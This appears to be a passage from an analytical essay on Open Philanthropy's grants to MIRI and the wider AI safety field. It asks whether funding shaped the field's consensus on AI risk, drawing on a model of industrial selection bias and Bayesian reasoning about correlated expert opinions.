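Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research the funder might support. It considered the second conclusion particularly tentative. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the possibility that made the cause urgent for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy compared the total output it reviewed to what an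 intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

The comments behind this verdict are in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Fallenstein and Kumar's paper got the most favorable reviews. Its outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. Of the two advisers who read it, one considered it about as promising as other safety research. The other found it less promising than usual and did not expect future AI systems to reason mainly by proving theorems.

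*Inductive Coherence*, one of the papers on logical uncertainty, presents a method whose answers improve the longer it runs. An outside reviewer pointed out that the method takes an enormous amount of time, and suspected that someone who had to stop it early could not tell how far its current answer was from the final one. An adviser worried about safety, because good reasoning was guaranteed only eventually, and until then a system could be certain of something it had not proved. The outside reviewer thought that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities." The reviewer was also enthusiastic about the general area, and admitted to having looked at other MIRI papers without much care.

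Another outside reviewer found several gaps in the proofs of a paper on learning from delayed information. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied to the reviewers point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He conceded that the argument was somewhat lax, and a colleague posted clarifications. Such specific criticism suggests that Open Philanthropy had found reviewers willing to read the work closely and say what they disliked.

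The advisers were less detached. MIRI (2016) noted in its grant announcement that Open Philanthropy had also expressed interest in funding work related to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. All four advisers had helped write that paper, so they were comparing MIRI's agenda with a research direction of their own. Amodei and Steinhardt had also doubted MIRI's approach for years. Their verdict could still be right, and the outside reviewers were mostly unimpressed with the technical work too. But Open Philanthropy had no outside opinions on relevance to compare with theirs.

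### MIRI's answer

MIRI described the reviews as generally negative and most of the criticisms as reasonable, but argued that two of the papers the reviewers disliked had led directly to logical induction. One paper was about respecting logical relationships, such as the rule that the probabilities of two incompatible statements cannot add up to more than 1. The other was about learning from patterns, such as noticing that no digit of pi seems to come up more often than the rest. Soares agreed that neither paper was especially compelling by itself. He explained that the simplest ways of achieving the two aims were incompatible, and that trying to combine them had produced the more important result.

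Soares traced much of his disagreement with the advisers to two beliefs. He thought that making a very intelligent system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than they expected. He also thought basic research was more likely than they believed to change what kind of transformative AI people built first. Few of the reviewers' technical objections bear on either belief, so a MIRI researcher could accept most of them and keep working on the same agenda.

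Before the review, MIRI predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. Yudkowsky gave a reason in an email that Soares attached to the reply. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, so a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

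If MIRI was right about this, the poor reviews are weak evidence against its research, because they would have been poor whether or not the research was good. But then outsiders have hardly any way to check the research. People who already trust MIRI can dismiss the reviews, while others have no reason to start trusting it because they can't judge its work.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for the institute to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave it $500,000 for one year. The grant was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget and the largest the institute had ever received. Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose a figure that would accurately signal its attitude.

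Open Philanthropy's main reason for giving MIRI anything was that the verdict might be wrong. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess its work. Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about that work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply and see better how the research could help. His history with MIRI could also explain his optimism, and the two explanations are hard to separate because people who spend years on a problem usually get to know others who work on it.

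Open Philanthropy also hoped the grant would bring more people and a wider range of ideas into the field. MIRI had recently begun a second research program, closer to machine learning, which might turn out better. It had also helped other useful people and projects get started, it shared Open Philanthropy's values, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. But Open Philanthropy believed MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

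The advisers and the people deciding on the grant generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early work on stating the value alignment problem. Open Philanthropy knew that MIRI had published detailed writing on the problem as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention to it. The people who rejected MIRI's solution still credited it with publicizing and sharpening the problem they wanted to solve, which is an unusually direct acknowledgment of intellectual debt.

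In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to stop renewing its support for MIRI within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. Its next grant, in October 2017, was $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field had written a very positive review of logical induction. Second, Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

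Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still favored skepticism about MIRI's research. One enthusiastic expert is encouraging, but a funder that keeps asking will eventually find one for many kinds of research. The review was enough because Open Philanthropy needed only a reasonable chance that the research would prove extremely valuable, and it thought the case for such a chance was now much more robust. It could accept that case without having to believe that MIRI's approach would probably work.

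In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another two-year grant, which it increased that November to a total of $2,652,500. This overlapped with the 2017 grant, so MIRI's annual support roughly doubled again. Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before, and its committee for effective altruism support set the amount by combining its members' judgments, so the increase did not reflect a new technical assessment. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $7,703,750 in 2020. Including a separate $150,000 for a program to retrain people for AI safety work, the five grants total about $14.8 million.

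### Sharing the problem and rejecting the research

Suppose an engineer tells a town council that a bridge is about to collapse and offers to fill the cracks with a resin he invented. The councilors agree that the bridge is dangerous, but after several tests they decide that the resin is useless. Rejecting the resin shows that they can disagree with him, but the tests gave them no information about the bridge. If they believe it is dangerous only because he showed them the cracks, their belief still depends on him.

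Open Philanthropy agreed with MIRI that value alignment was a real problem, but it declined to provide most of the money MIRI's research program could have used. It also thought MIRI assigned an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents. Its review of MIRI's research is good evidence that Karnofsky and his advisers did not defer to MIRI in general, which makes it somewhat more likely that they examined the danger critically too. But Open Philanthropy sent MIRI's mathematics to anonymous professors and never did the same with Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's argument for a catastrophe. Many more people would have been qualified to comment on that argument than on the mathematics, and much more of the cause depended on it.

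### The echo chamber

One of Karnofsky's reservations about the cause was that he and his colleagues might be in an "echo chamber," where their closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced their belief that AI risk was important. He didn't consider this a fatal concern and referred readers to his earlier post on hits-based giving for the reasons.

In that post, which Open Philanthropy published in spring 2016, he argued that avoiding such circles would mean giving up too much. He spent his time with the people whose values and ways of thinking he found most congenial, and he lived with some of them. A rule against taking advice or grant proposals from friends would exclude many of the opinions he valued most. If a handful of projects account for most of a funder's impact, rejecting even one because it came from a friend could outweigh all the gains from greater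 impartiality.

This is a reasonable argument about grants. But Karnofsky also wrote that close relationships greatly increased the risk of judging the evidence badly, and that they would be a major problem if he were trying to find the giving opportunities with the strongest evidence. Such relationships are therefore a larger problem for anyone asking whether AI is dangerous.

He listed five safeguards:

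1. Always tell the people making a decision about relevant connections.
2. Actively look for other viewpoints before deciding, including the best counterarguments.
3. Where practical, have key staff understand the most important issues themselves instead of relying on friends and advisers.
4. Keep asking how relationships might be distorting their view.
5. Get input from staff who have no relevant conflicts of interest or social ties.

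Open Philanthropy clearly made an effort to hear from people outside the usual circle. The 25 conversations and the outside reviews of MIRI both included such people, but neither rigorously tested the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The third was hard to follow on the question of timing. Karnofsky admitted that his ideas about which human abilities would be hard to reproduce in a machine were far behind those of his advisers, so he had to rely on their judgment. In his post on hits-based giving, he allowed for this by recommending a high-trust relationship with a well-informed person as an alternative to doing all the work oneself.

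On the fifth safeguard, Open Philanthropy's staff had little distance from the subject. The write-up of the first MIRI grant mainly reflects the judgments of Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky. Two of them had worked at FHI, and the third shared a house with one of those two. They still decided against the larger grant, so close ties did not automatically lead to funding. Outsiders could not observe the first and fourth safeguards, which concern what people told their colleagues and asked themselves.

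Karnofsky wrote that the best grants would often seem to outsiders to rest on speculation, thin evidence and a self-reinforcing bubble. He may be right, but many bad grants look the same. Knowing who recommended a grant and how they were connected to its recipients helps readers tell the good from the bad.

In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organizations it worked with. It announced the change in a footnote to its post on hits-based giving and edited the post to match. Staff still had to tell decision-makers about such relationships. Open Philanthropy made the $3.75 million grant to MIRI two months after the change.

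## How grants can spread a funder's view among researchers

In 2016 Karnofsky knew of only a few people who had thought hard about AI risk. Many people now work on it full time, and Open Philanthropy is by far the field's largest donor. Its grants could have spread its view of the danger by going to people who already agreed, drawing newcomers into the field, steering researchers toward certain questions, or giving people a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

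### Four routes

A funder can spread its view without changing anyone's mind by giving grants to researchers who already agree with it. Suppose 100 of a field's 1,000 researchers think AI is dangerous, and a foundation that shares their view gives grants to 50 of them. The field has as many worried researchers as before, but those 50 can now hire students, hold conferences and publish more than their colleagues, so anyone who reads the literature will come across their opinion more often.

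Open Philanthropy's fellowship for young AI researchers mildly favored people who were open to the funder's concerns. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, Karnofsky called the fellows some of the best AI researchers at their career stage and praised their openness to less mainstream topics that Open Philanthropy considered most important, such as the alignment problem. Students who thought such a topic was silly would have had little reason to apply, though those who were open to it could still conclude that there was little to worry about.

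Karnofsky also hoped the fellowship would bring new people into the field. He wanted the fellows to learn from the AI safety community and wanted it to be common knowledge in AI that safety work was "a good career move." A year earlier, in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) had described the basic plan as moving the relevant research fields ahead "in terms of quality and in terms of size." He pointed out that nobody can run experiments on the long-term future of civilization, but a funder can at least track whether a field is growing. Growth is a sensible thing to measure, though a field can grow whether or not the danger it studies is real.

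Events and courses can recruit people too. Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 in 2016, partly because the institute's 2015 conference seemed to have led many prominent people to take AI safety more seriously. Open Philanthropy also supports BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and in September 2026 took over the funder's grant program for people changing careers. Someone who takes a course may be persuaded by good arguments, but the field also offers them colleagues, a research topic and perhaps a salary, which would be just as attractive if the arguments were bad.

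Open Philanthropy's steering is easiest to see in its grants to professors. Dewey thought that the funder's research interests were a little unusual and hard to communicate, so he spent a lot of time talking with professors and their students about which projects would be most useful. He also held a workshop for grantees and potential grantees. He reported that they quickly took to the alignment problem and explored ideas close to their earlier work from an angle nearer to what Open Philanthropy thought necessary. The practice has continued. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the funder's staff describe "creative steering and reshaping" of proposals, as well as finding gaps in the field and creating new grantees to fill them.

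A funder can steer research this way without favoring any particular result. A researcher with a grant to make AI systems follow their operators' intentions will usually start by assuming that this is a serious problem. If most of the money pays for solutions, fewer people will study whether the problem is as dangerous as the funder thinks.

In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Karnofsky described why people might hold back criticism. He repeated a joke that a philanthropist never again tells a bad joke, because everyone laughs. He said he valued criticism, but many of the people he dealt with didn't know that or never believed it. Robert Wiblin, who was interviewing him for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, mentioned that Good Ventures was the organization's largest funder, but didn't think this had changed the interview.

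Open Philanthropy had already run into this problem in 2015, when it added $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's first grant competition. It explained in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that the institute was both its partner in finding good research and an organization seeking its money. The institute therefore had an incentive to present the proposals in a good light, and Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's information had implied. This distortion concerned the quality of the proposals and isn't evidence that anyone misstated their opinion about AI.

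Karnofsky feared that paying people to discuss misuse would lead to premature regulation. His fear suggests another incentive, since people who make their living by discussing a danger have a reason to keep others interested in it. It is very hard to find out how often such incentives have silenced doubts about AI risk, because someone who decides not to publish a criticism usually leaves no record of it.

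### Honest researchers and a biased field

Philosophers of science have studied how a sponsor can bias a field without corrupting anyone in it. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with drugs that suppress an irregular heartbeat. Many doctors believed these drugs would prevent heart attacks. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown was cautious, and his group judged a drug by whether patients lived longer, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks.

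Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth's views did not change after he began working with the companies, but with their support he and others like him published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Even researchers without industry money adopted their method. In 1989 a large randomized trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then the drugs may have killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

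Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner built a computer model to check that this could happen even if money had no effect on any researcher's beliefs. In it, 20 researchers compare giving no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, with a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, every researcher runs trials of the option they think is better. They then update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

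The researchers' methods differ, so some will record more successes for the drug than others would. A researcher may therefore honestly conclude that the drug is better. The sponsor influences the researchers only by finding those whose methods make the drug seem more than, say, three percentage points better than it is, and paying them to run more trials.

Occasionally a newcomer replaces a researcher and learns the methods of someone already in the field. The newcomer is more likely to learn from researchers who run more trials. If researcher *k* runs *E<sub>k</sub>* trials per round, the newcomer adopts *k*'s method with probability *E<sub>k</sub>* divided by the total number of trials that all the possible teachers run.

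For example, suppose there are 20 possible teachers who each run 75 trials, and five of them use methods that make the drug look better than it is. The newcomer has a 25% chance of learning such a method. If the sponsor pays each of those five to run another 100 trials, they run 875 of the 2,000 trials, and the chance rises to about 44%, even though no researcher has changed their mind or their method.

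In the simulations, even modest funding from the sponsor made researchers significantly less likely to agree on the better option, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. The funding did not have this effect when all researchers used equally accurate methods, because the sponsor could not select them by accuracy. An independent agency that funded the most productive researchers made agreement on the better option even less likely, since the sponsor's money had helped some of them qualify. Agreement became considerably more likely when the agency ignored trials the sponsor had paid for.

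*Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) objected that no real company knows in advance how each scientist's methods are biased. In the paper's model, the company starts without this knowledge and learns from the results of the scientists it funds. It could still prevent agreement on the truth, and when methods varied enough, it could lead the field to the opposite conclusion. A second funder that chose scientists at random counteracted much of the effect. The paper suggests trying lotteries among proposals that have passed a quality check, which is almost the reverse of Dewey's grants to professors he had got to know.

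### A foundation and a drug company

Like the sponsor, Open Philanthropy chooses people partly for their approach to a question, and its money makes them more productive. Its grants to professors also pay for students, who learn from those professors what to study and how. Other donors who then look for established experts on AI safety will often find people whose careers Open Philanthropy has supported. It also contributed $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation planned to spend on AI safety research in 2023 and 2024.

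But a drug company makes money from a drug that sells, even if it doesn't work. If AI is not dangerous, Open Philanthropy has wasted its money and would presumably want to know. To keep its financial interests out of the matter, it also announced in October 2026 that, by default, it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. A foundation can still be attached to its past decisions, particularly after spending a lot on them, but that is a weaker motive than profit.

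Holman and Bruner also assume that the sponsor prefers the worse treatment, because they want to know whether a sponsor can mislead a field. If the sponsor were right and most researchers were using poor methods, the same mechanism could spread the truth faster. Their model therefore shows that a field can come to agree with its funder even if the funder is wrong, but it can't show whether Open Philanthropy is wrong about AI.

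The comparison is too favorable to Open Philanthropy in one respect. Researchers eventually tested the heart drugs in a large trial with a clear result, and some of those with industry money played leading roles in it. Researchers can test how today's AI systems behave, but nobody can run a trial of whether a future system will cause a global catastrophe, so a mistaken opinion about that could last much longer.

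The model also has only one small community, and every newcomer trains with someone in it. Open Philanthropy helped build a new field next to a much larger one, machine learning, whose researchers get most of their funding from companies, universities and governments. If its grants have produced agreement, that agreement should be strongest among safety researchers and much weaker among machine learning researchers in general.

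### How much of the field's money it provides

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Dewey described the grant as an active partnership, unlike the usual arrangement in which a funder pays a group to do what it would have done anyway. The grant came to about $10 million a year, while all spending on AI safety in 2017 was, by one estimate, about $9 million.

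According to *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Open Philanthropy also gave more than $5 million to establish Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2021 it gave the center another $11 million over five years. In 2018 it promised FHI up to £13.3 million. The Future of Life Institute depended much less on Open Philanthropy, whose early grants to the institute were small compared with Musk's $10 million. In 2021 the institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million.

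Estimates of Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding vary with what one counts. According to Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money came mainly from the MIRI donor Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million. Benjamin Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of donors last updated on November 1, gives figures for 2025 and 2026.

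| Year | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants | Approximate share | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | 57% | The three funds above, from McAleese's figures |
| 2024 | Not given | More than 50% | All philanthropic funding, as Todd estimated it |
| 2025 | $409 million | 72% | About $566 million from the donors Manifund lists |
| 2026, expected | $1 billion | 54% | About $1.85 billion from the donors Manifund lists |

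These shares are rough because, as Manifund warns, some money is counted twice when one donor gives to another. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 also includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Open Philanthropy's own total for technical AI safety, security and building the field was $351 million that year, up from $168 million in 2024. Using the $351 million figure lowers the 2025 share only to about 69%.

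Open Philanthropy committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Among older research groups, Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three.

Open Philanthropy's share is falling in 2026 mainly because Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing for AI safety in 2025. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's share would be about 62%. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, also provides about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 grant round, and Tallinn provides most of the rest.

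A single organization can be more dependent than these averages suggest. Todd wrote that groups eligible for Good Ventures' money often got 80% of their funding from it, which he called an extreme degree of centralization. He also mentioned think tanks outside the United States, probably more than 20 of them, that didn't want to appear influenced by an American organization.

But none of these shares includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese estimated that four companies spend about $32 million a year, using staff numbers from before the recent boom. Researchers at these companies may have encountered Open Philanthropy's ideas as students or received its grants, but they don't depend on it for their salaries.

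### Who thinks AI is dangerous

Safety researchers do appear to be more worried than machine learning researchers in general. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Two years later Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The closest questions in the two surveys were these:

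| | Safety researchers, 2021 | AI researchers at large, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Staff at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Berkeley's center and Open Philanthropy, and some former OpenAI staff | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals |
| Replies | 44 of about 117 (38%) | 2,778 (about 15%) |
| Question | How likely is it that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended? | How likely is it that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power? |
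| Median answer | 30% | 10% |

The difference in wording may explain part of the gap. The safety researchers had more outcomes to count, because a future could be drastically worse than it might have been even if humanity survived and remained in charge. A smaller share of the AI researchers replied, and those who found the subject absurd may have been less likely to take part, which would make the true gap larger. Researchers within each group also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show.

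Almost all the organizations in Bensinger's sample were either Open Philanthropy itself or groups it had funded. The main exception was DeepMind, which belongs to Google. His survey is useful for learning what these people think, but it can't show whether they would think the same without the grants.

Some of the difference in views predates the grants. In Müller and Bostrom's 2012-2013 survey, people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence thought an existential catastrophe was three times as likely as the most cited AI researchers did. People worried about AI risk were already gathering in the same places before Open Philanthropy made it a priority.

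AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and in all three surveys the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. So there is no sign that years of grants to safety researchers made the typical AI researcher more worried. But the field grew enormously in those years, and the later surveys reached many people who had not been in it in 2016.

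Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $100,000 over two years through MIRI, renewing its support from December 2016. The Future Fund, a short-lived foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave it $250,000 for survey work in 2022. AI Impacts could influence the answers through its choice of questions. But it invited people based on where they had published, not what they thought about AI risk, so its sample is much less vulnerable to selection by the funder than Bensinger's.

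Safety researchers may also repeat one another's opinions. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews from 2023 and 2024, the interviewer asked participants to rely on their own understanding of the world and defer to others as little as possible. That is a good instruction, but people can't always tell which of their beliefs they worked out for themselves.

### Did Open Philanthropy build its own consensus?

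Critics argue that the field's members and donors together produced its agreement. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have become a single "epistemic community," with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their view, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

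They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. The student decides on a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading safety research posted by other members. Nobody has to bribe or deceive the student, but most of the arguments the student hears come from people who already share the concern, and a donor can pay for the campus group, the forums and the career advice.

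This is a plausible account of how many people entered the field, but people can learn true things in a close community as well as false ones. Medical students also hear mostly from people who believe in germs, but medicine has a great deal of evidence that doesn't depend on what doctors think of one another. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so safety researchers have to rely more on argument, and it matters more whether capable people outside the community have tried to find mistakes in those arguments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a similar concern that, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, these researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths.

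People in the field have worried for years about its dependence on a few donors. According to *2018 AI safety literature review and charity comparison*, Nick Beckstead was probably the field's most important source of money, because he was an officer at Open Philanthropy and also managed the Long-Term Future Fund. The reviewer thought he was well informed, but did not want the field's vitality to depend on one person.

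Defenders can reply that many people were convinced before anyone paid them. This is clearly true of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and Russell had raised the problem of specifying a machine's goals before Open Philanthropy funded his center. It is harder to say of people who joined later, who now make up most of the field. A student may be convinced years before receiving a first grant, but if a course or website that Open Philanthropy supported convinced them, its money still contributed to that view.

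Open Philanthropy has also funded people it disagreed with. It supported MIRI despite having "strong reservations about their research agenda," according to its 2017 grant write-up. It helped pay for the 2015 competition that funded 37 projects, including work on autonomous weapons and on the economic effects of AI. It later offered prizes for essays that might change its mind. These examples are good evidence that it tolerates disagreement about what to study and how. Grants to capable people who think the risk of a catastrophe is negligible would be a better answer to the critics, who suspect that Open Philanthropy's money crowds out that opinion.

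The most practical reply is that few others would fund this work. Dewey reported in 2017 that hardly any new funders had appeared, although public interest in advanced AI was growing. The Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in 2022, by McAleese's estimate, and collapsed with FTX that November. Even in July 2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big donors were all long-standing ones, apart from the OpenAI Foundation. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from people newly convinced of the danger.

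If Open Philanthropy had waited for others to fund it, much of this research would not exist, including some that could have shown Open Philanthropy's fears to be exaggerated. That is a good defense of the grants, but it also means few safety organizations could have grown large without persuading Open Philanthropy or another donor who already shared its concern.

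## How much the agreement of funded researchers counts as evidence

If ten researchers with grants from Open Philanthropy all think AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. They may have taken the view from a common source, and Open Philanthropy may have selected them for holding it. Probability theory shows how much each of these would weaken the evidence.

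### Bayes's rule and conditional independence

According to Bayes's rule, new evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by its likelihood ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Let *H* be the claim that the risk is serious, and let *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> stand for the agreement of a first and a second researcher. The likelihood ratio for both agreements together is

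P(*A*<sub>1</sub> | *H*) / P(*A*<sub>1</sub> | not *H*) × P(*A*<sub>2</sub> | *A*<sub>1</sub>, *H*) / P(*A*<sub>2</sub> | *A*<sub>1</sub>, not *H*)

The first factor is the first researcher's ratio. The second depends on how likely the second researcher is to agree, given that the first does. If their opinions are conditionally independent, you can replace the second factor with the second researcher's own ratio and multiply the two. Conditional independence means that once you know whether *H* is true, knowing the first opinion doesn't help you predict the second.

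Two good researchers will often agree just because both tend to be right, and this does not violate the condition. The condition fails if they also tend to be wrong together, for instance by relying on the same mistaken argument.

### Ten researchers and one argument

The numbers in this example are made up. Every researcher has read the only argument that AI is dangerous. If the risk is serious, the argument looks persuasive to a competent reader with probability 0.8. If the risk is not serious, the probability is 0.4, since a mistaken argument can also look good. Each researcher agrees with probability 0.9 if the argument looks persuasive and 0.1 if it doesn't.

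If the risk is serious, the probability that a given researcher agrees is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it isn't, the probability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. One agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.42, or about 1.76.

Someone who treats ten agreements as independent will multiply 1.76 by itself ten times and get about 288. But all ten researchers read the same argument, so the correct calculation has to treat the argument's appearance as one event that affects all of them:

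(0.8 × 0.9<sup>10</sup> + 0.2 × 0.1<sup>10</sup>) / (0.4 × 0.9<sup>10</sup> + 0.6 × 0.1<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 2

The table shows what happens to a person who starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

| Researchers who agree | Ratio if multiplied | Resulting probability | Correct ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 30.6% | 1.76 | 30.6% |
| 2 | 3.10 | 43.7% | 1.97 | 33.0% |
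| 3 | 5.47 | 57.8% | 2.00 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 288 | 98.6% | 2.00 | 33.3% |

The first researcher raises the probability by more than ten percentage points, and the other nine together add less than three. Their agreement is evidence that the argument looks persuasive, just as ten people who read the same bathroom scale can establish what it shows, but not whether it is accurate. Such an argument looks persuasive twice as often when the risk is real as when it is not (0.8/0.4), so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 2, even with a thousand researchers.

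A person who reads the argument and sees that it looks persuasive gets the full factor of 2 from that alone, so the ten agreements add nothing. Karnofsky was roughly in this position by 2016. He had read Bostrom and found the argument worth acting on, so he could learn little from hearing that people he funded had read Bostrom and reached the same conclusion.

The estimate can rise past the ceiling only if someone tests the argument in a way that ordinary readers do not. Suppose a careful critic looks for hidden mistakes in it. She accepts the argument with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious, but only 0.6 if it isn't, because she sometimes finds the flaw. Her acceptance multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by 1.5, which raises the probability from 33% to 43%, a larger change than the last nine readers produced.

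### When the funder chooses people who agree

Suppose a funder awards ten grants, all to people who it knows think the risk is serious. The grantees will agree whether or not they are right, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is 1, and someone who thought the claim 20% likely to be true would still think so. This holds even if each grantee reached the conclusion independently. The agreement doesn't count against the claim either, since a funder can select people who are right.

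To learn something from the grantees, you need to know how many people the funder considered and how many of them disagreed. The same ten grantees can be evidence for the risk or against it, as the numbers from the example show:

| Candidates considered | Agreed and got a grant | Disagreed | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 10 | Unknown | 1 | 20% |
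| 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 1/3 | 8% |

If only 10 of 100 candidates agree, the argument evidently does not look persuasive. It is three times as likely to look unpersuasive if the risk is not serious (0.6 against 0.2), so in this case the agreement of ten grantees is a reason to doubt that the risk is serious. A fair count would also have to include people who never applied because they thought the argument was silly.

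Real funders rarely filter this strictly, and accepting even a few people who disagree makes a surprising difference. Suppose the funder accepts everyone who agrees and one in five of those who don't. If the argument did not look persuasive, about 64% of the grantees would disagree with the funder. Ten grantees would then be very unlikely to all agree, so the ratio is back to almost 2. If the funder accepts only one in a hundred of those who disagree, the ratio for ten agreeing grantees is about 1.35.

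How much the agreement of funded researchers counts as evidence therefore depends heavily on how Open Philanthropy would have treated capable applicants who thought the danger was negligible, if more of them had applied.

### The effective number of opinions

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a common source reduces the value of a group. Suppose *n* people each estimate some quantity, their errors all have the same variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, and the errors of any two people have the correlation *r*. The average of their estimates then has the variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has the variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*. The two averages are equally precise if

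*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

and *m* is the effective number of opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty opinions are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones. As the group grows, the number approaches 1/*r*, so a thousand opinions with this correlation would still be worth less than two. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty opinions are worth about 6.9, and no group is worth more than ten.

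*Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper about groups of small language models, takes the formula from the statistics of cluster sampling. Twenty people from one village tell a pollster less about a country than twenty people from twenty villages. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that a set of dependent sources with normally distributed errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

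The formula assumes that everyone is equally reliable and that every pair of people is equally correlated. In a real field, two former students of the same professor are probably more alike than two strangers. The correlation also has to be between people's errors, not their opinions, because good forecasters' opinions are correlated with the truth and therefore with each other. Nobody can measure this correlation for opinions about an AI catastrophe, because that would require many similar questions with known answers.

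The formula also measures the precision of an average, which differs somewhat from how strongly a set of yes-or-no opinions supports a claim. In the example with one argument, the correlation between two researchers is 0.53 if the risk is serious and 0.63 if it isn't. The formula makes ten of them equivalent to between 1.5 and 1.7 independent researchers, but only about 1.2 independent agreements would produce their joint likelihood ratio of 2. The formula also ignores how the researchers were selected, so it can assign a high value to ten people whom a funder picked because they agreed.

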